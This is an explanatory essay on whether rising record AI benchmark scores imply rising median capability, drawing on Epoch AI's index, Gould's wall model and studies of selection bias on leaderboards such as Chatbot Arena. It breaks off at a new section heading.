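# Whether rising maximum capability across AI systems implies rising typical capability

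## What "maximum" and "typical" mean, and the argument that joins them

An AI system's capability is how well it performs tasks. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or jobs with a rule for scoring the results, and often report progress as a series of record scores. Maximum capability, also called frontier capability, is the highest score that any system in a stated population reaches at a given date. Typical capability is the middle score in a stated population, usually the median, with half the members scoring higher and half lower.

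A recent release shows why rising maximum capability may not imply rising typical capability. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the maximum. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, lists it at 173.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 169.8 for the runner-up, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 also came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 65. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic itself recommends a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most tasks, and he expects no appreciable difference between the two for most purposes. A user who already had Opus 5.5 and followed that advice kept using the same system for most tasks.

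### Putting capability on one scale

A maximum and a median can be compared only on the same scale, and the simplest is percent correct. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%, according to the Hindustan Times report *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. No system can score above 100%, and a benchmark stops separating systems once most of them get close. Each score also covers only one kind of task. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%, so which system holds the record depends on the test.

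Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, averages scores across several kinds of task. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The average is still bounded, and a score means little outside its own version of the index. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, at 64.9 on June 9, 2026, and the company scored it at 60 a week later under version 4.1.

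The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, has no ceiling. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams. Suppose one model has taken only an easy benchmark and another only a hard one. A third model's scores on both give an idea of how much harder the hard one is. With enough of these overlaps, a computer can search for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores.

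Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the rule that connects ability, difficulty and score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The formula subtracts the benchmark's difficulty from the model's capability, multiplies the result by the benchmark's slope, and uses an S-shaped curve to convert that into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's worked example uses two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. To climb from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

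The formula also translates Fable 5.2's 3.6-point lead over Carbon into expected benchmark scores. It predicts more than 99% for both models on ARC-AGI, so their scores there would barely differ. On an equally steep benchmark with a difficulty midway between the two models, it predicts about 59% for Fable 5.2 and 41% for Carbon.

Only differences between ECI scores are supposed to carry meaning. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero is arbitrary, so a model at 173 is not "15% better" than one at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

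The scale assumes that a single number captures what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind ECI, say this is false and adopt it for simplicity. They found, for example, that Claude models tend to beat the prediction on a coding benchmark and fall short of it on one that involves images. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distance between two models' scores depends on the choice of S-curve, and that other curves can fit the data just as well. Benchmark data can therefore usually show which model is better, but not by how much.

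Capability scales are good enough to show whether a median rose, because that depends mostly on the order of scores. But whether it rose as much as the maximum depends on the distances between scores, so the choice of scale can decide the answer.

### Five populations

"The best AI" and "typical AI" are both incomplete until somebody names the population. There are at least five to choose from.

- Attempts by one model. Models vary from run to run, so one model can fail a task nine times and solve it on the tenth. The maximum is the best attempt and the typical value is what a single attempt tends to achieve. The Intelligence Index mostly reports single-attempt success: where Artificial Analysis runs an evaluation several times, it averages the runs and does not keep the best.
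- Settings of one model. Many models now come with an effort setting, which Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, describes as controlling how much work the model does on a request, including how many files it reads and how many steps it takes. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five settings and got scores from 58 to 66. The highest setting used 11 times as many output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) as the lowest. ECI cannot show this variation, because it gives each model one value: Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 at 158.6 for both low and extra-high effort.
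- Models released. In March 2026 OpenAI released four versions of GPT-5.4, which Epoch AI puts at 157.9 (Pro), 156.2 (standard), 149.0 (mini) and 146.5 (nano). The maximum of that small population is 157.9 and its median is 152.6. Across developers the range is much wider. The AI writer Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, where the leaders score in the sixties.
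- Models deployed. These are the models that people can actually run on a given date. The population leaves out anything withdrawn or kept inside a company, and it includes old models still in service. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index with 60 but was unavailable, as Artificial Analysis noted at the time, so the best model anyone could use was Claude Opus 4.8, at 56.
- Units of use. Here each message, task or token counts once, whichever model handles it. The usage-weighted median is the capability level below which half of all use falls. A mediocre model with a billion requests a day pulls on it far harder than a record-holder that few people can afford.

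The median model on a leaderboard is probably more capable than the median released model, because leaderboard models are chosen largely for their strength. Epoch AI prioritizes leading releases from the main labs when choosing what to test, and its staff called the coverage of smaller models "spottier" in a discussion of ECI's launch. ECI also leaves out any model without at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%.

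Trend lines are even less representative of the typical model, because they usually follow the running maximum, the highest score reached so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the default method, which keeps a model only if it scored strictly higher than every earlier release. Epoch AI's finding that progress on ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 was about the best score. A running maximum can stall, as it did for roughly a year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but unlike a median, it can never fall.

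### Why the bare implication fails

Five imaginary systems, A to E, score 30, 48, 50, 52 and 70. A handles 10% of all use, B 45%, C 20%, D 15% and E 10%. Each row below shows one change to this starting point.

| Change | Maximum | Median system | Usage-weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 50 | 48 |
| Add F, scoring 90, with no users yet | 90 | 51 | 48 |
| Retire A; its users go to B | 70 | 51 | 48 |
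| Add F and two weak systems scoring 35, with no users yet | 90 | 49 | 48 |
| Same systems; most of B's users (40% of all use) move to D | 70 | 50 | 52 |

Adding F raises the maximum by 20 points and the median by one. Retiring A also raises the median by one point, without changing the maximum, although no system has improved. If F is added along with two weak systems, the maximum rises but the median falls.

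The small effect of F is not a quirk of these numbers. One new system at the top shifts the median by half the distance between two neighbours in the middle of the ranking. How strong the newcomer is makes no difference: F could score 90 or 9,000 and the median would still be 51. Where systems crowd together in the middle, the shift is tiny. (If B, C and D were far apart it could be large, but that would be a fact about B, C and D.)

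So a higher maximum does not logically imply a higher median. The only logical constraint is that the median cannot exceed the maximum. Whether the two rise together is an empirical question.

### The argument in five premises

People who infer general improvement from a new record are usually relying on facts about how AI develops and spreads, often without stating them, rather than making a logical mistake. The full argument has five premises and concludes that when the record rises, what people ordinarily get from AI improves too, perhaps after a delay.

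1. The record rises because systems improve, and not because developers try more of them or because the spread widens (the spread is how far apart the systems in a population score). If this is false, the record-holder is the top of a larger or more scattered group, and the middle of the group may be exactly where it was.
2. The record score is not a lucky measurement. If it is, the true maximum has risen by less than the reported one, possibly not at all, and there is less improvement to pass on. The leaders can be very close: in Epoch AI's table from mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro stands at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, each with a 90% interval more than ten points wide.
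3. Ordinary attempts share what the best attempt shows. If they do not, the ability is real but a user who asks once will seldom see it. The difference can be large when a developer makes many attempts and reports pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
4. Cheaper and weaker systems reach the same level after a limited delay. If they never do, the gains stay with people who can pay for the frontier, which for Fable 5.2 means $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. "Limited" is doing a lot of work in this premise, since a delay of six months and a delay of five years support very different forecasts.
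5. Users move to the improved systems. If they stay put, the median released model can get better year after year while the usage-weighted median does not move.

Not every conclusion needs all five premises. Whether the record-holder has become better at ordinary attempts doesn't depend on cheaper models or users' habits. A claim about the median released model requires cheaper models to catch up, but doesn't require users to switch models. Claims about ordinary use need the most premises, although if most users move straight to the record-holder, how long cheaper systems take to catch up matters little.

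If a premise is false, the argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true. Typical capability can rise while the record stays the same, as it did in the toy table when A was retired and when B's users moved to D. Cheaper models could also improve through work that doesn't depend on the frontier. Evidence against a premise is a reason to put less weight on records, but it doesn't show whether the median has risen. That requires measuring the median, using test results for weak and middling systems as well as strong ones and, for the usage-weighted version, data on which systems people use.

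## How a record can rise while the middle stands still

The argument's first premise is that the record rises because systems improve. But a maximum can go up for three different reasons, and only one of them reliably takes the middle along. Suppose five systems score 30, 41, 50, 59 and 70, so that the record is 70 and the median is 50. Each of these changes lifts the record to about 80:

- Shift. Every system gains 10 points. The scores become 40, 51, 60, 69 and 80, and the median rises to 60.
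- Wider spread. Every system moves half as far again from the middle. The scores become 20, 36.5, 50, 63.5 and 80, and the median stays at 50.
- More draws. Developers get no better at building systems, but they build fifteen and not five. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 17, the best of five averages about 70 and the best of fifteen about 80. The median stays near 50.

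Nobody could tell these three cases apart from the record alone. The lowest score is more informative, because it rises to 40 after the shift and falls to about 20 in the other two cases.

### How much extra draws can do

The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. That average rises to 2.5 for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000, so each tenfold increase in draws adds less than the one before.

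The reason is how fast the tail of the curve thins out. The chance that a single draw lands more than t standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). With n draws, the expected number beyond t is therefore about n × e^(−t²/2), and the record should sit near the point where that number is one. Solving for t gives

t ≈ √(2 ln n)

which comes to 2.1 for 10 draws, 3.0 for 100 and 3.7 for 1,000. These are too high by about half a standard deviation, because e^(−t²/2) overstates the tail, but the formula gets the slow growth right.

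The number of AI models has grown quickly. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 253 models in January 2025 and 651 by December on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models through one interface. If each model's capability were an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the expected maximum would have risen from about 2.8 to about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean.

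On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the extra draws would raise the record by about 2 points, given that the 60 models from 2025 in the table Epoch AI published with its September 2026 data have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The record rose by 12.4 points that year, from 142.7 (OpenAI's o1) to 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro). OpenRouter's models are probably more varied than Epoch AI's sample, but even if their spread were twice as wide, extra draws would account for less than 4 points. At a standard deviation of 6, OpenRouter would have needed about a million models for draws alone to produce the full 12.4-point rise.

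Even 0.3 is probably too high, because models are not independent draws. Demirer and colleagues found both fine-tuned models (existing models trained further) and distilled ones (small models trained to imitate a larger one) in the market. Related models like these tend to have similar scores. If the scores of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, the gain from extra draws would fall from 0.3 to about 0.2. Most new developers were also unlikely to set records because they specialized in open models, which anyone can download and run. The number of companies with closed models stayed fairly stable, and every ECI record in 2025 went to a closed model from OpenAI or Google.

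The weak point in this calculation is its assumption of a normal distribution, because extra draws raise the maximum more when the tail is fatter. For an exponential distribution, going from 253 to 651 draws raises the expected maximum by 0.95 standard deviations, three times as much as for a normal distribution. For a power law in which the share of systems above a score x falls as 1/x³, the expected maximum grows with the cube root of the number of draws, so the same increase raises it by 37%. The median doesn't change in either case.

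The shape of AI capability's upper tail depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Percent correct has a ceiling, which rules out a long upper tail. A gain of 5 ECI points went with a doubling of the time horizon, so the same models could have roughly normal ECI scores and heavy-tailed time horizons. At that rate, the 2 points that extra draws might add to the ECI record would mean a time horizon about 30% longer.

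### Counting records

There is a way to test the "more draws" explanation without knowing anything about tails. Put the models in order of release and count how many beat everything before them. If the population never changes, the tenth model is as likely as any of the first ten to be the best so far, so its chance of setting a record is 1/10. For the 149th model the chance is 1/149. The expected number of records among 149 models is the sum of these chances:

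1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/149 ≈ 5.6

Only the order of the scores matters here, so the answer is the same for thin tails and fat ones.

Epoch AI's analysis covers 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. If the population were unchanging, the chance of 17 or more records would be well under one in 100,000. Records would also become rarer as the list grew, because each new model would have more predecessors to beat. The 55 models from 2025 would be expected to set about half a record in total, but they set six.

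The pattern continued into 2026. The Epoch AI table from September covers 230 models released since the start of 2023. An unchanging population of that size would give about 6 records, but the table has 19, including 11 from January 2025 or later. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A surge in releases would not explain this, because doubling the number of models ever released adds only about 0.7 to the expected number of records.

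Epoch AI favours leading models when it chooses what to test, which inflates the count of records, but not nearly enough to explain it. If Epoch AI had left out nine weaker models for every one it tested, the expected number of records among all 1,490 would still be only 7.9. An expected count of 17 would require more than 13 million models.

Dependence between models is a more awkward problem. GPT-5 Pro is a variant of GPT-5, and o3-pro is a variant of o3, so those records are near-repeats. Excluding the two variants leaves 15 records. A developer can also hold a model back until it beats the current leader, and some of the winning margins are small enough to be measurement noise. I.i.d. draws aren't a realistic model of the industry, so the one-in-100,000 figure shouldn't be taken literally. Still, it is hard to see how these problems could explain 17 records when six were expected.

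So the population of new models has changed, but the count does not show that all of it has improved. The 11 records since January 2025 all belong to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the list would be the same even if no other developer had improved.

### The pace of the frontier

Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the 17 record scores in the same series, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit puts the bend on April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 ECI points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

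| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The speed-up is better established than its date, which could be more than a year earlier than estimated. When Epoch AI resampled the record scores 2,000 times, the two-line model beat a single line in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalized the extra complexity.

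The later Epoch AI analysis separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, from the earlier non-reasoning models. The record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier models. Extending the reasoning trend to late November 2026 gives a record of about 168, with a 90% interval from 165 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 173.4 is near the top of that range. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method on November 4, according to its page *Our latest work*.

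More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. To address this, Epoch AI also drew a line between successive records and compared daily values in its April 2026 report, and it still found an acceleration. Three of the report's four measures showed it, all of them concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers during training. The fourth, built from the WeirdML coding benchmark, showed none. This is another reason not to assume that AI in general is improving at the frontier's pace.

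### Gould's wall

That leaves the possibility that the spread has widened. Biologists have long argued about the same problem. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's *Full House* (1996) is about trends that people misread because they follow an extreme or an average and ignore the variation around it. His main example is the complexity of living things. Picking out the most complex organism of each age gives a ladder: "bacteria, fern, dinosaurs, dog, man", as Clean Language's *Has biological progress had too much to drink* quotes the book.

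Gould explains how life's maximum complexity could rise without any push towards complexity. Life began about as simple as life can be, next to what Gould called a left wall. Descendants varied in both directions, but they had no room to become simpler and plenty to become more complex, so the maximum crept upwards. Yet in extracts that prof-pangaea collected in *Progress vs. Variation Part II*, Gould points out that bacteria were the most common form of life at the beginning and still are.

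In a toy model, sixteen AI systems all start with a score of 0. In each generation, half the systems at every score have a successor that scores 10 points higher, and the other half have one that scores 10 points lower, except that no score can fall below 0.

| Generation | Systems at 0 | At 10 | At 20 | At 30 | At 40 | Maximum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
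| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 10 |

The record rises in a straight line, although attempted steps are as likely to go down as up. The median also rises, because the wall blocks some of the downward steps, but it gains only 10 points while the record gains 40. The most common score at the end is still 0.

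*The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity* criticizes Gould for playing down the functional improvements that came with complexity. Its title refers to his image of a drunkard who staggers at random beside a wall and ends up in the gutter. *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* accuses him of misrepresenting what other biologists believed about progress. Both criticisms concern how much of life's history the model explains and who deserves credit for it, and neither affects the model's arithmetic.

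The book also describes the opposite case. Baseball players stopped hitting .400 over a season, and Gould attributes this to better play. As the general standard rose, batting averages clustered more tightly around a steady mean, so the extremes disappeared. A stalled record is therefore poor evidence that the ordinary performer has stopped improving.

### Is something pushing the whole population?

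The biologist Daniel McShea made the argument testable in 1994. The survey *Evolutionary Trends* explains that a trend is passive if the forces acting on different lineages push in mixed directions, and driven if they mostly push the same way. Both kinds of trend can raise the maximum and the mean. *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (McShea 1996) calls the best-known evidence for rising complexity "highly impressionistic", separates complexity into four independent types, and reviews the evidence on the maximum and the mean for each.

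One of McShea's tests is whether the minimum rises. In a passive trend, the simplest members stay near the lower limit of complexity, whereas in a driven trend the minimum rises along with the maximum. For AI, the test should track the weakest models released each year. Counting older open models would hold the minimum down, because they remain available and their scores don't improve. For example, people who downloaded LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, can still run it, and it scores as badly as it ever did.

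In the Epoch AI table, the lowest score among each year's releases rose from 54 in 2023 to 87 in 2024, 128 in 2025 and 142 in 2026, far more than the maximum rose. Much of this increase probably comes from a change in which models Epoch AI tested. The table's early years include many tiny models, such as a 2024 coding model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Among the 2025 and 2026 models with a size in their name, the smallest has 20 billion. If Epoch AI had kept testing the weakest new models it could find, the minimum would surely have risen by less, and we can't tell from this table whether it would have risen much at all.

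McShea's other test compares ancestors with their descendants. If complexity increases in most lineages, the trend is driven. *Evolutionary Trends* points out that the descendants of a species near the wall will probably be more complex than it was under either kind of trend, so a useful comparison starts from a species with room to become simpler or more complex.

An AI product line, in which a developer keeps replacing a model with a successor of the same name, is roughly equivalent to a lineage. The product lines below are all small or mid-sized models, not flagships, and their scores come from Epoch AI's September table.

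| Line | Early model | Later model | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024: 117.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025: 143.0 | 16 |
| Gemini Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash, May 2024: 122.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026: 157.1 | 16 |
| GPT mini | GPT-4o mini, July 2024: 126.9 | GPT-5.4 Mini, March 2026: 149.3 | 13 |
| Gemma, about 30 billion parameters | Gemma 2 27B, June 2024: 122.4 | Gemma 4 31B, April 2026: 142.4 | 11 |
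| Llama, 7 to 8 billion parameters | LLaMA-7B, February 2023: 96.0 | Llama 3.1-8B, July 2024: 115.4 | 14 |

All five lines rose, at rates close to the reasoning frontier's 14 points a year. The occasional drops were small. Llama 3.1-8B scored one point below Llama 3-8B, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.3 below its predecessor. LLaMA-7B started fairly low, so its line is weaker evidence than the others. GPT-4o mini is a better starting point because it scored 126.9 at release, when the record was 130, which left its successors plenty of room to score lower.

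This looks like a driven trend, and it is the best evidence here that the record's rise is more than a widening spread. This evidence has two weaknesses. First, a developer can give an old name to a bigger and more expensive model, so scores under that name rise without anyone getting more from the same resources. This is least likely to explain the gains in the Gemma line, where model size hardly changes, but that line also improves the slowest. Second, all five lines belong to large companies that kept investing in them. A small developer whose second model was no better than its first may never have made a third, and may not be in the table.

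Trends within product lines also don't establish the trend across the whole population, because trends can differ by scale. *Evolutionary Trends* gives two examples. The minimum of a whole group can rise while each lineage within it only spreads out, and a whole group can spread out passively while its lineages are driven in opposite directions. Both could happen in AI. Weak product lines might die out and new ones start higher, so that the minimum rises without any line improving. Or some developers might chase records while others deliberately make smaller, weaker models that run on a phone, so that the record rises with no particular effect on the middle.

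A trend can be partly driven and partly passive. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, developed a way to separate the two parts and applied it to the size of fossil rodents, among other things. If the Gemma line's 11 points a year were typical of all models, then about 11 of the frontier's 14 points would be a shift and the other 3 a widening, but that assumption is very uncertain. Testing a random sample of OpenRouter's 651 models, and a new one each year after, would provide much better evidence about the middle than any number of new records.

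## When the top score is partly luck

Even if systems really are improving, a record score can exaggerate by how much, because every benchmark score is a measurement:

measured score = true ability + noise

True ability here means the average score a system would get over an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Noise is the luck of which tasks or voters it happened to get. The noise averages out to zero for a system chosen in advance, but not for the winner, because a system usually comes first by being both good and lucky. The highest of several measured scores therefore tends to overstate the true ability of the system that earned it. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

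Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, is a convenient example because the noise in its scores is easy to calculate. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard deviation of the noise as about 347/√n points after n votes between evenly matched models, or about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

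Suppose a developer enters several equally able variants of a model, collects 3,000 votes on each and publishes only the best score. On average, the published score will be 3.6 points too high with two variants, 9.8 points too high with 10 and 14.3 points too high with 50. A 14-point lead implies that the published variant beats each of the others 52% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

Singh and colleagues estimated the overstatement for 50 variants at 17.7 points, using the √(2 ln n) approximation, which gives values that are too high. Arena, which runs the site, got about 11 points from a simulation. The bias shrinks if the winner keeps collecting votes, because the new votes played no part in selecting it. Another 3,000 votes would halve the bias.

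### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers did enter many variants. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues sampled 5,864 Arena matchups and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 10 private models to Google, 7 to Amazon and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Developers could withdraw any of these and publish only the best.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where most of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but it means that noise alone was enough to rank one copy above four models that outranked the other copy.

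The bigger dispute was about a simulation in which, in its current version, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points. Arena was replying to an earlier figure of 100 points, but its main objection applies to both. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, points out that the simulated variants differ in true ability, so the gain combines luck with the benefit of finding a better model.

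A rough calculation supports Arena on this. If the best of 20 variants scores 50 points above their average, the standard deviation of their measured scores would be about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, noise would account for only about 6% of the variance, and so about 3 of the 50 points. The other 47 would reflect voters' real preference for that variant. The practice is still unfair to a developer who enters only one model, and Singh and colleagues show that it can let a weaker family of models outrank a stronger one.

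Users also get none of the gain if the developer releases a different version. Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry was customized for human preference, and Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. The ordinary version did significantly worse when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

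Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until the model received 2,000 fresh votes. (If the earlier votes still counted, these would reduce a 14-point overstatement to about 9 points.) LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 applies a similar label to every model tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also required developers who list a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Neither policy sets a fixed cap on variants or requires anyone to publish how many were tested.

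### How much luck is in a published ranking

Sorting noisy scores creates selection bias, even without private testing. For five equally able models with independent noise of 2 points, the average errors from first place to last are +2.3, +1.0, 0, −1.0 and −2.3. Luck therefore inflates the maximum but hardly changes the median, so the measured gap between them is too large.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this bias by recreating it on random samples of a benchmark's tasks. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, they draw 268 at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models again on that sample. The top model on the sample usually scores higher there than on the full benchmark. They average this excess over 5,000 samples and scale it down, because a smaller set of tasks is noisier. The result is the correction to the top score, and the same procedure gives a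 correction for every other rank.

They applied it to 14 benchmarks, including these five:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
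| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

A leading tier is a group of models that the benchmark can't rank against each other. The largest corrections, of 3 to 4 points, are on benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the correction for luck is only 0.9 points, although there are 173 entries and a single score near 79% has a standard error of 1.8 points. Models tend to fail the same tasks, so much of the luck affects their scores similarly and doesn't change which one ranks first. Most entries also score too low for luck to put them in first place.

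Still, the estimated inflation of 0.9 points is large compared with the usual margin of a new record. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may have been real improvements, but the scores alone are weak evidence of that.

As a check, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.4 points on average before correction and by 0.7 afterwards. The method corrects only for luck in which tasks are in the benchmark, not for variation between runs of the same model or for variants that a developer tested and discarded.

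### What hidden variants do to a lead

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, address the discarded variants. They first tested, without accounting for these variants, how many leads are statistically significant on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks 395 models on six benchmarks. They took 394 claims that one model beats a closely ranked model from another developer, and divided each lead by its standard error. A lead must be at least about 1.64 standard errors to pass the usual 5% test. The median lead was 0.17, and 391 of the 394 failed.

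The audit shows that a model's exact rank means little, but models at the top of the board can still be better than those in the middle. Neighbours on a board of 395 models are bound to be close, and the small gaps between them add up. If a typical gap is 0.17 standard errors, models thirty places apart should differ by about five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be luck.

Hidden variants become important for the few leads that pass. An outsider can't know how many variants a developer tested, so Yang and Chen calculate how many the developer could have tested before the lead stopped being convincing. The answer depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated, meaning how far they share the same good and bad luck. Each independent variant gives the developer another chance of a lucky score, while testing more perfectly correlated variants gives no extra chances. Yang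 and Chen find that the 27 variants from the Meta case can be equivalent to anything from 5 to 19 independent ones.

The result is therefore a curve showing the largest number of hidden variants a lead can survive, given the lowest correlation between any two variants. The top model on the first version of the leaderboard led by 2.61 standard errors. This lead could survive about 13 hidden variants at a minimum correlation of 0.42, and about 17 at 0.56. To survive 27, it would need a minimum correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for error in the curve's other inputs. Another claimed lead, on the second version of the leaderboard, was 3.01 standard errors and survived 27 variants under every adjustment at a minimum correlation of 0.56.

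The correlation is hard to pin down even when all the variants are available. Yang and Chen trained five variants of one small model and tested them on two benchmarks, MMLU, with 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, with 1,319. Across all the questions pooled, the variants' results had a correlation of about 0.9. But the leaderboard weights the two benchmarks equally, so GSM8K, which is smaller and noisier, contributed 91% of the variance in the combined score. The variants' results were much less correlated on GSM8K, and the correlation of their combined scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample. An outsider choosing between 0.46 and 0.92 for a family of models that only the company has seen is mostly guessing.

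### Remedies

The cleanest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and report its score on a second set. The second score has no selection bias as long as nobody uses it to choose again. If developers use the results to build their next variants, the second set gradually becomes another practice set. Larger benchmarks also help, but halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

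Disclosure would deal with the hidden variants more directly. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every tested variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. With a published count, readers could at least find the right point on Yang and Chen's curve. Yang and Chen would also ask for a record showing that the developer fixed the list of candidates before seeing any results, since a count alone can't show that. If all the scores are public, a statistician can test them jointly and assume much less.

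### Could luck produce a rise that lasts for years?

If luck inflates every year's record by the same 0.9 points, the measured rise from one year to the next is still correct. Luck could produce a lasting rise only if this inflation kept growing, but the extra inflation from adding more entries soon becomes tiny.

SWE-bench Verified gives a rough idea of how much luck can raise a top score. Suppose that all 173 entries were equally able and that each score had independent noise with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the most that 500 pass-or-fail tasks allow. The best score would then be about 6 points too high on average. For it to be 12 points too high, there would have to be more than ten million entries. The 12.4-point rise in the ECI record during 2025 corresponds to roughly 24 percentage points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and 57 on one with ARC-AGI's, if the benchmark's difficulty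 is midway between the old record and the new one. Luck could explain a few months of small records on one leaderboard, but not a rise of that size, let alone several years of such rises.

It can also explain some of the changes in first place. In November 2024, Google took the lead on Chatbot Arena on the 14th, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google regained it on the 21st. Singh and colleagues doubt that Google could have done this without testing several variants at once. The size of the rise in the top score over a year or more is therefore more trustworthy than the number of new records or changes of leader.

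Training towards a particular test is a more plausible source of a misleading long-term trend, because developers can keep getting better at it. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its accuracy on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that the result doesn't carry over to human votes on its site, because an AI judge graded ArenaHard. The experiment still shows that a model can make a large and repeatable gain on one test without improving on another. Detecting this requires different kinds of test, because the model really has improved at questions of the kind it trained on. This is one reason to prefer a trend across ECI's 41 benchmarks to a trend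 on any one of them.

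## The best attempt and the ordinary attempt

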